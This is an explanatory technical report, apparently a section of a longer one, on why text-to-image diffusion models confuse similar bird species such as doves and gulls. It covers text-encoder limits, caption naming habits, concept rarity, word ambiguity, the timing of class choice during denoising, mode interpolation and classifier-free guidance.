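OFA had no contrastive training and learned to produce its answers word by word. It also differs from CLIP in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the training task. The two components of BLIP are a closer comparison because they belong to one model, and the contrastive component was again much more biased. Larger image encoders didn't help CLIP, which named the other object's colour between 84% and 94% of the time across nine versions.

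The test used fruit and vegetables instead of birds, but the same mechanism could affect the word "dove". If much of what CLIP associates with "dove" is whiteness and open sky, a photograph of a white gull in flight will match the word fairly well, whatever its bill looks like.

### Information that similarity scores miss

These experiments measure how well CLIP matches text to images, which isn't quite what an image generator needs. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) examines whether the missing information is absent from the embeddings or lost when they are compared.

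The researchers used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. On three datasets, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped between 50% and 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to predict a given object's colour from a single embedding. On one dataset with eight possible colours, the probe was right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% of the time from text embeddings, when tested on pairings of object and colour it had never seen.

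As a check, the researchers trained encoders to record the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes scored much lower on these encoders, at 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain information about which colour belongs to which object, but the similarity calculation doesn't use it. Applying a simple linear transformation to the text embeddings let the calculation use some of this information.

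Stable Diffusion doesn't use the similarity score to generate images. Its denoiser receives the text encoder's full output, with one set of numbers for each piece of the prompt, whereas contrastive training compares a single embedding for the whole caption. The denoiser could learn to use information that the similarity score doesn't reflect, so CLIP's poor results on matching tests are weaker evidence about image generators than they first appear.

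This finding only partly helps explain the dove case. The probe shows that the encoder preserves the colours given in the caption "blue cylinder and red cube", but the prompt "dove" gives no detail about the bill for the encoder to preserve.

### Later contrastive encoders

Many newer systems use SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's loss with a sigmoid loss. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) explains that this loss doesn't need the softmax calculation across the whole batch. This makes training more efficient, but an encoder still learns to tell a dove from a gull only if training presents the two as alternatives.

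Whether newer encoders appear to handle structure better depends on the test. *Long Story Short* (2025) reports strong results for SigLIP on two established benchmarks. One of them, Winoground, tests whether a model can match two images with two captions that use the same words in different orders. But *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, October 2026) reports that 22 encoders of this general type scored at or below chance on a more tightly controlled test.

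One paper argues that earlier benchmarks were too easy because the paired images showed entirely different scenes, with 97% of pixels changing on average. In its own 1,776 pairs, the scene stays the same except for one edit, such as a red tin becoming a blue one, and only about 8% of pixels change. To pass, a model must give both correct image-caption pairings a higher similarity than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one time in six.

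This set-up can produce scores below chance. If a model gives two nearly identical images almost the same embedding, it will tend to prefer the same caption for both and so fail the item. A model that scored captions at random would not have this tendency, so it would fail less often.

Delisle and Perona generated their images with AI and checked each by hand. They tested changes in features such as colour, number and position, but not anatomy. The result is still relevant to mixed-up birds because a dove with a gull's bill differs from a normal dove in only a small part of the image, and these encoders often miss changes of that sort.

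Naming a bird and describing the scene are partly separate skills, so a model can improve at one without improving at the other. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) presents a training method that improves performance on tests of structure, but the resulting model lost some accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers think this is because the model represents the whole scene more fully, while ImageNet rewards attention to the main object.

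### Encoders trained on text

According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a Google language model. *GRAN-TED* (2025) reports that newer generators increasingly use large language models like those behind chatbots, including some that also process images.

T5 learns to fill in missing stretches of text, while most large language models learn to predict the next piece of text. Both are much bigger than CLIP's text encoder. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compares a CLIP text encoder with 354 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), a T5 encoder with 4.7 billion, and language models with 7 to 9 billion.

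A model trained only on text learns which words occur in similar contexts, without matching them to images. People write similar sentences about doves, pigeons and gulls, such as "A ___ landed on the roof", so the model learns to treat those words similarly. CLIP can also leave doves and gulls close together, in its case because their images look alike and are seldom contrasted in the same training batch.

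Text can also distinguish doves from gulls. Doves coo, gulls steal food, and a field guide may describe both bills in detail. A large language model could therefore contain far more information about doves than CLIP does. But this information isn't paired with images, so the denoiser still has to learn from captioned images what a "slender bill" looks like and when to draw one. The information also may not reach the embedding of a short prompt like "a dove".

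Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the use of T5 in Google's Imagen might explain why it followed complex prompts better than generators that used CLIP. Later comparisons don't give a consistent ranking. In *DiT-Air* (2025), CLIP did best on most measures and T5 consistently came last, but a text-only language model did best on GenEval, which tests how well images follow their prompts. In *i1* (2026), T5Gemma, a newer model with the same general design as T5, beat both a modern version of CLIP and the large language models. The studies used different versions of each encoder and different generators, so the type of encoder may not be the only reason the results differ. These comparisons measure general image quality and prompt-following, so they can't show which encoder best separates a dove from a gull.

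Khurana and colleagues consider both CLIP and T5 inadequate for species, because neither learned from large numbers of species names paired with photographs. Their results fit this view. FLUX.1-dev, which uses both encoders, did only slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 with CLIP alone. TaxaAdapter, which did far better than either, adds embeddings from a species model to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and leaves the original denoiser unchanged. The researchers also trained new connections between the embeddings and the denoiser, so the improvement can't be attributed to the species model alone. But much of the original problem apparently lay in the information the denoiser received.

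### How an unfamiliar animal takes shape

A text encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the generator normally uses only the final output. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) gave the generator's denoiser the output of earlier layers instead. The resulting pictures show what the denoiser can produce from the prompt at each stage of encoding. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5. For each prompt, they generated four images from every fourth layer.

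The researchers compared 20 familiar animals, such as the kangaroo, owl and ostrich, with 27 less familiar ones, such as the dik-dik, grebe and spoonbill. They measured familiarity roughly, by the number of visits to each animal's Wikipedia page. The names of the familiar animals also appeared more often in a large set of training captions. Human annotators used reference photographs to help them judge whether each image showed the right animal.

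In DeepFloyd, familiar animals appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while accurate pictures of unfamiliar ones came mostly from the top layers. Early pictures of the unfamiliar animals showed an animal of no particular kind, later ones showed the right broad group, such as a mammal or bird, and the last ones showed the animal in the prompt. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, by contrast, the first meaningful picture usually looked much like the final animal, and later layers mostly refined the details.

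The images from DeepFloyd progress from an animal to a bird to a spoonbill, but this doesn't show that the encoder stores a hierarchy of categories. An embedding that gradually moved closer to "spoonbill" in a space organised only by similarity could produce the same images. The denoiser also learned to use only the final layer's output, so a generic animal may be its default response to unfamiliar input rather than a picture of what the encoder has computed so far.

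When the generators failed on simple prompts about coloured objects or spatial relations, some earlier layer had produced a correct picture about 80% of the time, so the encoder had apparently had the right information and lost it. This rarely happened with unfamiliar animals, and Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder probably never had the information in those cases.

For the prompt "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black instead of green at every layer the researchers examined. They suggest that "black bear" is so common in the training data that the model made the bear black even though "black" described the bird.

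Most kinds of prompt failed only 10% to 25% of the time, much less than the error rates Khurana and colleagues found for species, but the tasks were very different. Toker and colleagues tested whether a generator could draw a distinctive animal with an unusual name, not whether it could distinguish that animal from its closest relatives. Grebes, spoonbills and bee-eaters are each a group of several species, so a picture of any member could pass, and a spoonbill's bill is hard to mistake for anything else. The annotators were also told to be lenient.

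## Why does the training data separate birds so poorly?

An image generator can learn how doves differ from gulls only if the captions on its training images distinguish them, and many don't. Some captions use only the general term "bird". Some species rarely appear in captions, and a few bird names, including "dove", also appear in captions about other things. Researchers have measured the effect of rarity across dozens of models, so the evidence for it is fairly strong. The evidence on the other two problems comes from smaller studies that were not designed to test birds.

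### Photographs labelled "bird"

People who see a picture of a dog usually call it a "dog", not an "animal" or a "Scottish terrier". Psychologists call this default level of naming the *basic level*. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues described it in 1976, and *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) summarises their experiments. Participants named a pictured fruit "apple", not "golden delicious", and they confirmed that something was a chair faster than they confirmed that it was furniture. They listed many more properties for "car" than for "vehicle", but only a few more for "sports car" than for "car".

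A basic-level word like "bird" suits conversation because it already conveys wings, feathers and a beak. But to draw a dove, a generator needs the few details that "dove" adds. Suppose 700 of 1,000 dove photographs on the web have captions that say only "bird". Those 700 photographs help a model learn what birds look like in general, but they don't connect the word "dove" to a slender bill. If gull photographs have the same caption, these captions give contrastive training no signal for separating the two birds.

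According to the same summary, the basic-level habit may also be stronger for things that look typical of their kind. People would then often call a penguin by its own name, but would more often call an ordinary-looking bird such as a dove just a "bird".

Studies of human naming have found that experts prefer more specific names in their own field, so a birdwatcher is more likely than a non-expert to caption a photograph "mourning dove". The species names on the web probably come from a minority of the people who post pictures of birds.

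Other captions don't even name the parent concept. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) checked five large training datasets for pairs whose image and caption shared no concept. The share of such pairs ranged from 5% in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, to 36% in YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Flickr users often describe the occasion instead of what the picture shows. The researchers also judged 200 pairs from each of four datasets by hand and got similar figures.

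### Captions rewritten by a model

Developers can replace captions like these with new ones written by a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. The caption "Sunday morning" might become "a bird on a fence". That is an improvement, but whether the new captions include species names depends on whether the model uses specific names like "dove" or general ones like "bird".

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested how often two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, use basic-level words. They took 50 images from each of 565 everyday categories and asked each model to describe the main subject "in minimal words". Llama's answers contained the basic-level word 60% of the time and Molmo's 52%. Both models used basic-level words slightly more often for living things than for objects. When the prompt told them to answer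 as experts, the rates fell to 54% and 49%.

These figures are rough. The test searched each answer for the expected word, so a synonym would count as a miss. The results also don't separate more specific names from more general ones. The published test statistics are too large. The counts for Llama's expert effect give a value of about 14, not the published 77. With more than 28,000 images per condition, 14 is still far more than chance would produce, but the effect is small. Asking a model to act as an expert did not make it name things as an expert would.

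A captioning model that works from the image alone could remove species names as well as add useful words. "Mourning dove at my feeder" might become "a bird at a feeder", and the training data would lose one of its few captions that name the species. Giving the model the original caption could prevent this. Larger models may recognise more species than these two, which have only 11 billion and 7 billion parameters, and training captions are usually longer than the minimal answers in this test. There doesn't seem to be a published count of species names before and after rewriting, so the overall effect is unknown.

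### How often a concept appears

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do worse on concepts that are rare in their training data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including two of bird species, and counted each one in three steps:

1. They indexed the nouns in every caption. For a name of several words, they looked for captions that contained all of them, in any order.
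2. They used an image-tagging model, RAM++, to find images that showed the concept. The tagger worked from short descriptions of each concept written by GPT-4.
3. They counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the image matched.

The third step matters for birds because a caption about releasing a white dove at a service of mourning contains both words of "mourning dove", and only the image check would exclude it. However, the check works only if the tagger can recognise a mourning dove. The researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false matches, which also excludes some true ones. Their list of the rarest concepts includes "ladle" and "letter opener", which suggests that the count misses quite a lot.

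More than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the size of the datasets, and concepts that were rare in one dataset tended to be rare in the others. A developer who switches to a different web dataset will therefore probably find that the same species are rare.

Accuracy rose with frequency in a *log-linear* pattern, which means that each tenfold increase in examples adds roughly the same number of percentage points:

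$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

Here *n* is the number of matching pairs, *a* is the accuracy the line gives for a single pair, and *b* is the gain in accuracy from ten times as many pairs. The table gives average accuracy for two CLIP models with the same architecture, one trained on 12 million pairs and the other on 400 million.

| Matching pairs for the concept | Trained on 12 million pairs | Trained on 400 million pairs |
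|---|---|---|
| None found | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

For a species that appears 100 times less often than another, the expected difference is 2*b*. In the larger dataset, accuracy falls 13.6 points, from 70.7% in the last row to 57.1% in the row for 10–100 pairs. In the smaller dataset, it falls 25 points.

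The logarithm also means that closing the gap takes many more photographs. With the larger dataset's value of *b*, about 6.8, adding 100 photographs would raise accuracy by about 3 points for a species that has 50, but by only about 0.06 points for one that has 5,000. The rarer species would need 5,000 photographs in total to gain 13.6 points, and 500,000 to gain another 13.6.

Accuracy of over 50% for concepts with no matching pairs looks odd. The strict count probably missed some examples, and some tests offer few answers to choose from, which makes a correct guess more likely.

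### Is rarity the cause?

Each row of the table contains different concepts, so rarity may not be the only reason for the gap. Many of the rarest names belong to bird species and aircraft models, which look much like related species or models and would be hard to recognise however often they appeared in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern after removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and again in a dataset made entirely of synthetic images. Neither check rules out that things with rare names are also harder to recognise for other reasons.

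A better test is to train a model on rare concepts more often, as *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) did with CLIP-type models. The model beat a comparison model on rare ImageNet categories after processing half as many samples, and did almost as well on common ones. Rarity itself therefore seems to account for part of the gap. The log-linear pattern also appeared in this study, although some frequent categories scored lower than it predicts.

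Udandarao and colleagues had seen similar dips at high frequencies in their two smallest datasets. They suspect the dips come from words with several meanings, such as "bear" and "watch", and broad words such as "dog". Common words are also likely to have more uses, so frequency alone doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended one.

### Rare concepts in image generators

The evidence is weaker for image generators than for CLIP. Udandarao and colleagues tested 24 generators, mainly using an automatic score that measures how attractive a picture looks, not whether it shows the right bird. Existing human ratings didn't follow the trend consistently, so the researchers ran a small study. Six people compared Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures with real photographs, and the likenesses were better for figures whose names appeared more often in the training captions. Faces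 are a reasonable comparison for species because personal names, like species names, don't describe appearance.

The researchers also made a test set of 290 of the rarest concepts, including the tropical kingbird, Kentucky warbler and black rosy finch. They tested three generators on it by comparing 25 very rare concepts with 25 frequent ones. For each generated picture, they searched a collection of real photographs for the closest match. The match showed the right concept less often for the rare concepts, by 13 percentage points for Stable Diffusion XL, 11 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 8 for Dreamlike Photoreal. With so few concepts, the ranking of the generators may not mean much. The failures included a prompt for a chuck-will's-widow, a nocturnal American bird, that produced a picture of something else.

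Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better on a birds-only test than on the broader species tests described earlier. *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* reports that a classifier recognised the requested species in 27.3% of 42,000 pictures covering 525 kinds of bird. The prompts included the species name and the word "bird". The researchers attribute the difficulty to many of these species being rare in the training data, but they didn't count how often each one appeared.

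Later work mostly supports the link between rarity and error. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks images down into recurring visual features, to compare real pictures with those from four generators. Features that were common in real images tended to appear at about the same strength in generated ones, but the strength of many rare features differed greatly. The features aren't species, so the study didn't measure this pattern for birds.

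*LongCat-Next* (2026) describes web data as dominated by generic portraits and common objects, and its developers rebalanced their own collection of about 300 million image-text pairs. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) explains that rebalancing is harder with captioned images than with a labelled collection because one caption can mention several things. Adding a picture of a rare dove on an ordinary rooftop, for example, also adds another rooftop.

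When a species is rare in the training data, an image generator can draw a more common relative instead. Suppose the data contains 10,000 photographs of one dove species and 100 of another, and the text encoder gives both names almost the same embedding. The denoiser gets nearly the same input for either name, so it learns to draw the two species in proportion to their photographs. A prompt for the rarer species would produce it about 1% of the time. *RADIANCE* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for unusual combinations, such as a dolphin with thorns, where the model's strong tendency to draw an ordinary dolphin suppresses the thorns.

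None of this explains a bad picture for the plain prompt "dove", since "dove" is a common word.

### Peace symbols, weddings and soap

Images captioned "dove" also probably include far more white birds, emblems and soap bottles than a random sample of pigeon-family photos would. A white dove with an olive branch is a symbol of peace, and Dove is a brand of soap. Wedding companies release white "doves" that are often domestic pigeons, while people who photograph a grey bird in the street are more likely to call it a pigeon. No count appears to have been published, though a caption index like the one Udandarao and colleagues built could provide it.

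*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* used the prompt "A person is washing hair with Dove shampoo" to test whether one word could affect a picture in two ways at once. The double effect appeared in all 12 images, where the additional object was presumably a bird, and in none of the 12 images made without the word "Dove". Someone who wants a picture of a dove has the reverse problem, but the result indicates that DALL-E 2 linked the soap brand and the bird through their shared name.

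In another of the study's prompts, "a person jay walking and a bird", the word "jay" affected the kind of bird in 11 of 12 images. This never happened when "crossing the street unlawfully" replaced "jay walking". The word apparently influenced the species even though it was part of an unrelated expression.

The same study tested 17 prompts containing words with two senses, such as "bat" and "fan", and both senses appeared in about 80% of the images. The researchers chose prompts that would produce this effect, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary prompts. Except for "bass" and "date", the words produced only one sense unless the context suggested the other. More explicit wording, such as "fruit bat", usually prevented the problem. By analogy, "dove" alone might mostly produce a bird, while "a dove at a wedding" or "a dove for peace" would bring out the symbol. Newer models may behave differently.

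Bird names cause similar trouble in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Besides the titmouse with mouse features, *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* reports a failure with "teal", which is both a small duck and a blue-green colour. The researchers' sampling method exaggerated the colour, as it had the mouse features. They give these as examples and don't count how often such failures occur.

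*Fake it till you make it* found that when Stable Diffusion drew a butterfly for "papillon", adding the parent concept, "toy spaniel", or a dictionary definition to the prompt produced dogs instead. The model could evidently draw a small spaniel, which suggests that the error came from the word's other meaning rather than from the breed's rarity in the training data.

### Which errors to expect

| Cause | Example prompt | Expected error |
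|---|---|---|
| Captions that say only "bird" | A species whose photographs seldom carry its name | A generic bird that matches no species |
| Rarity | "Socorro dove", a species from one Mexican island | A commoner relative, such as a mourning dove |
| Competing uses | "Dove" or "teal" | White plumage or an olive branch; a blue-green duck |

The crabs described earlier fit the first row because they were recognisably crabs but not clearly the right species. They would also fit the second row if the model had blended several related species, so a single picture isn't always enough to identify the cause.

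When a model draws a gull for "dove", the error doesn't exactly match any of the rows, because a gull is a specific bird and "dove" isn't a rare word. The most likely explanation is that competing uses of "dove" tie the word to whiteness, and the text encoder only weakly separates sibling categories such as doves and gulls.

"Mourning dove" would make a useful test prompt, because the real bird is greyish brown and has little to do with the peace symbol. If the generator produced a white bird, that would point to the competing uses of "dove". A plain brown bird of no clear species would point to captions that say only "bird", and a city pigeon would point to the greater number of pigeon photographs.

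## How does the drawing process settle on one bird?

A diffusion model settles on a kind of bird as it removes the noise, not in a separate step. The bird's position and rough outline usually emerge first, and the choice between kinds that look alike tends to come late. A picture can therefore start out looking right for a dove and end as a gull or something between the two.

### Learning to predict noise

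To train the denoiser, a program takes a captioned image, adds a random amount of noise and has the network estimate that noise. Khurana and colleagues give the standard loss for this task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,\epsilon,\,c,\,t}\Big[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2\,\Big]$$

Here *z*<sub>0</sub> is the compressed training image, *ε* is the noise, *z*<sub>t</sub> is the noisy image, *t* is the noise level and *c* is the embedding of the caption. *ε*<sub>θ</sub> is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, and *θ* is the network's adjustable numbers. The loss is the squared difference between the real and estimated noise, averaged over many images and noise levels.

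This loss weights a bird's bill like any other part of the picture. If the bill covers 1% of the image, getting it wrong adds little to the loss, even though a birdwatcher might identify the bird by its bill alone.

Minimizing squared error also leads the model to average. If a noisy image is equally likely to contain a dove facing left or a dove facing right, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is halfway between the two and looks like neither. Subtracting the estimated noise from the noisy image gives a prediction of the finished picture. Early in the process, that prediction is a blurry average of all the pictures that are still possible. It sharpens as the noise falls and fewer pictures remain possible.

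### Layout first, then species

Noise hides fine detail before coarse structure because, as *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, fine patterns in natural images are weaker than broad ones. A small amount of noise can hide the edge of a feather, but it takes much more to hide the contrast between a pale bird and a dark roof. Drawing reverses this process, so broad shapes tend to appear first.

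The layout can emerge very early. In *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied Stable Diffusion 3, which takes 28 steps by default. By step 5, they could see where each animal in the prompt was likely to appear in the image, and whether two animals were likely to end up in the same place.

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) worked out when the drawing process settles which of two classes a picture will belong to. They ran the process part of the way, copied the unfinished image and let the two copies continue with different random noise. The finished pictures belonged to the same class about half the time if the copy was made early, as chance would predict, and almost always if it was made late. They call this transition *speciation*, by analogy with evolution.

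They measure time from the finished picture, so drawing starts at a large *t* and ends at 0. At time *t*, the noisy image contains the original picture shrunk by a factor of *e*<sup>−t</sup>, plus noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − *e*<sup>−2t</sup>). Speciation happens at about the time *t*<sub>S</sub> given by:

$$\Lambda\, e^{-2t_S} = 1$$

The quantity *Λ* is the variance of the images along the direction in which they vary most, which the theory assumes is the direction that separates the two classes.

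### A worked example with doves and gulls

The simplest version of the problem puts every image on a line. All the doves lie at a distance *m* on one side of a midpoint, and all the gulls lie at the same distance on the other side. The variance *Λ* is then *m*², and the formula becomes:

$$m\,e^{-t} = 1, \qquad t = \ln m$$

At time *t*, the center of each group is *m e*<sup>−t</sup> from the midpoint between them, and for most of the process the noise spreads each group over a width of about 1. The groups overlap almost completely while *m e*<sup>−t</sup> is far below 1, so the noisy image gives almost no clue to its kind, and they have separated once it is well above 1.

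As an invented example, suppose *m* is 100 for a bird and a ship, which differ across most of the picture, and 5 for a dove and a gull. The choice between bird and ship then comes at *t* = 4.6, and between dove and gull at *t* = 1.6. The table shows how certain the kind is at each stage, assuming that both kinds are equally common and that the noisy image is in the average position for its group.

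| Time remaining, *t* | Bird or ship | Dove or gull |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 50% |
| 4.6 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 53% |
| 1.6 | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At *t* = 3, the picture is certainly a bird, but the odds between dove and gull are still nearly even. The same rule applies to other large differences. If two poses each lie 50 units from their midpoint, the pose emerges at about *t* = 3.9, long before the kind of bird does.

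The late choice of species also has to fit the outline from the early steps. If those steps have produced long, narrow wings held stiffly over water, a gull fits better than a dove. An association between "dove" and birds in flight could therefore influence the species through the pose.

Biroli and colleagues tested their formula on five collections of real images, each with two classes. They trained a model on each collection and used a classifier to check which class the copies ended up in. The predicted times ranged from 0.56 to 2.05 and matched the changeover fairly well. These times correspond to values of *m* between about 1.7 and 7.8, so the value of 100 for a bird and a ship is much larger than any in these tests.

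The times also depend on image size. For pandas and seashores, the predicted time was 0.56 at 16 by 16 pixels and 1.25 at 32 by 32. The example is therefore a useful guide to the order of the choices, but not to their exact timing. None of the models used prompts, and pandas and seashores are not closely related categories, as two kinds of bird are.

Biroli and colleagues argue that the formula for the original kind of diffusion model also holds for flow-based generators, a family that includes Stable Diffusion 3. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same stages in models that work with discrete values instead of continuous ones.

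### Details that survive a change of kind

Real photographs are more complicated than points on a line. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to ImageNet photographs up to a chosen time, then had a diffusion model remove it without a prompt or class label. With a little noise, only small details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. At about half the full noising time, the results changed abruptly, and the new picture tended to show a different kind of thing.

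To measure this, the researchers compared an image classifier's responses to the original and new versions of 10,000 photographs. The similarity dropped sharply around the halfway point in the classifier's final output, which identifies the class, but fell gradually in its early layers, which respond to small local features. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a different measure and places the change of class at 60% to 70% of the noising time.

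Some small features stayed the same when the class changed. A leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. At another noise level, it turned into a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another example, a photograph of a dog turned into a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears.

Sclocchi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a class produces large parts and each part produces smaller ones, as a leopard has a head, which has eyes and ears. They calculate how well an ideal denoiser could recover each level. When there are many levels, the chance of recovering the class drops suddenly at a certain amount of noise, while the chance for the smallest parts declines smoothly. They also show that simple clusters, like those in the dove and gull example, can't reproduce the surviving details.

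The drawing process therefore tends to go from coarse to fine, but not always. A hooked bill might appear in the noisy image while the kind of bird is still open, and remain after the rest of the bird has become a dove, which would produce a mixed bird. This is a guess from these results, because the experiments started from real photographs and didn't test whether a prompt would have removed the leftover features.

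### A complete gull or a mixture of two birds

When an image generator draws a complete gull instead of a dove, the cause is probably different from when it draws a dove with a gull's bill. Suppose that, because of the captions and embeddings described earlier, the prompt "dove" gives a 70% chance of a dove and a 30% chance of another bird. A generator that had learned these probabilities perfectly would draw a complete bird of the wrong kind 30% of the time.

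The model's early predictions would still be mixtures. With doves at +5 and gulls at −5, the first prediction is near 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = +2, a blurred bird somewhat closer to a dove. As the noise falls, the image drifts towards one group and the prediction moves to +5 or −5, so the finished picture shows a sharp dove or gull.

Someone who generated four pictures would have a 76% chance of getting at least one wrong bird, but less than a 1% chance of getting four wrong birds. Extra denoising steps wouldn't lower these chances, because the generator is already following the probabilities it learned.

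An imperfect model can also get the proportions wrong. Biroli and colleagues warn that if a denoiser smooths over the sharp changes in the ideal calculation, it could produce realistic images but too many of one class. The share of gulls could then be above or below 30%, even if every bird looked real.

Smoothing can also produce blends. In the example of doves and gulls on a line, with both equally common, the ideal prediction for a noisy image at position *y* is:

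$$\text{predicted position} = m \tanh\!\left(\frac{m\,y\,e^{-t}}{1 - e^{-2t}}\right)$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and near the end of drawing this rise becomes almost a vertical step. With *m* = 5 and *t* = 0.1, moving *y* from −0.1 to +0.1 changes the prediction from −4.9 to +4.9, or from almost entirely gull to almost entirely dove. A neural network tends to learn a gentler slope, so an image near the middle gets a weaker push towards either bird and can end up between the two.

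Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with very simple data in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then used it to generate 100 million new ones. Some fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. The researchers call this *mode interpolation*. A mode is a region where the training examples concentrate.

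Training on more examples and using more denoising steps each made these in-between numbers rarer. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell in the wider gap. In a second test, with 25 clusters arranged in a grid, the model filled gaps only between nearest neighbours. When the researchers replaced the network's estimate with the exact one, the in-between numbers disappeared, which is good evidence that the network's smoothing caused them in these tests.

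The same researchers also trained a model on small images with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape had a 50% chance of appearing, and no shape appeared twice in the same training image. About 5% of the generated images contained two of the same shape. In the network's internal representation, these images lay between images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom. The blend had a square in both places, rather than a faint overlay of the two pictures.

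A model trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands produced some hands with six to eight fingers. Aithal and colleagues regard this as mode interpolation in real images. The photographs showed every hand against a plain background, so the result is evidence against the idea that generators draw bad hands only because training photographs hide the fingers. But the researchers inferred the cause from the result's resemblance to the shapes test, without checking the exact solution as they had for the clusters.

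If birds behave in the same way, blends should be more common between doves and gulls than between doves and ships, because similar kinds lie closer together. Blends should also be harder to notice. The gap between the numbers 1 and 2 was empty, but many real birds have bills and wings intermediate between a dove's and a gull's, so a blend could look like a species the viewer has never seen.

Aithal and colleagues found a warning sign for these blends. The prediction of the finished image usually settles near the end of drawing, but for the impossible samples it kept shifting. In the shapes test, a filter based on this instability removed 95% of the impossible images and kept 95% of the others. The filter was weaker on hands, removing 80% of the bad ones and keeping 81% of the good ones. It would probably miss a complete gull, because the prediction would settle normally.

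Removing smoothing altogether isn't a practical way to prevent blended birds, because smoothing helps a generator produce new pictures. Biroli and colleagues show that if a denoiser fitted a limited training set exactly, without any smoothing, every drawing would end as a copy of a training image.

### Guidance and the white dove

Most diffusion generators don't use the denoiser's estimate as it stands. They apply *guidance*, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. In the usual version, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced, the program runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

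$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big]$$

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty prompt, and *ω* is the guidance scale. At *ω* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Wei and colleagues used a scale of 7 for Stable Diffusion 3, following the official recommendation.

The difference in brackets moves the image towards whatever makes "dove" a more likely caption. By Bayes' rule, a scale of *ω* roughly raises that likelihood to the power *ω*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a white bird is 4 times as likely as a brown one to have the caption "dove", and a slender-billed bird is 1.2 times as likely as a hook-billed one. At a scale of 5.5, the ratio for white grows to 4<sup>5.5</sup>, or about 2,000 to 1, while the ratio for a slender bill grows only to about 2.7 to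 1.

Finished pictures don't follow these ratios exactly, because guidance acts on noisy images at every step. But the example shows how a strong association can overwhelm a weak one. Whiteness distinguishes dove pictures from pictures in general, so guidance amplifies it, even though many gulls are white too. The bill would distinguish doves from gulls, but the formula doesn't compare "dove" with "gull". The exaggerated mouse features and teal colour described earlier fit this explanation.

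Guidance still makes the model much more accurate. Stable Diffusion 1.5 used standard guidance when it reached the 27.3% accuracy on bird species mentioned earlier. Without guidance, it drew the right species only 5.3% of the time, according to *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling*. Many associations help to identify a bird, especially when the prompt names a species with distinctive colours.

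The same researchers replaced the empty prompt with the name of a similar bird. During drawing, a classifier identified a species that the predicted picture might be turning into by mistake. The program then exaggerated the difference between the requested species and that one. Accuracy rose to 32.3%, which fits the idea that standard guidance makes the wrong comparison for telling similar species apart.

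The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the same classifier to steer the drawing and to score the results, while standard guidance didn't use that classifier. Some of the extra images may have gained features that raised their scores without making them better pictures of birds.

In the same experiment, accuracy was 30.2% when the program used standard guidance for the first 30 of 50 steps and compared sibling species only in the last 20. This gave more than half of the improvement over standard guidance that the program achieved by comparing species from the first step. The species could apparently still change in some pictures after step 30, as the two-cluster theory predicts. But comparing from the first step was more accurate, so the early steps also influence which species appears.

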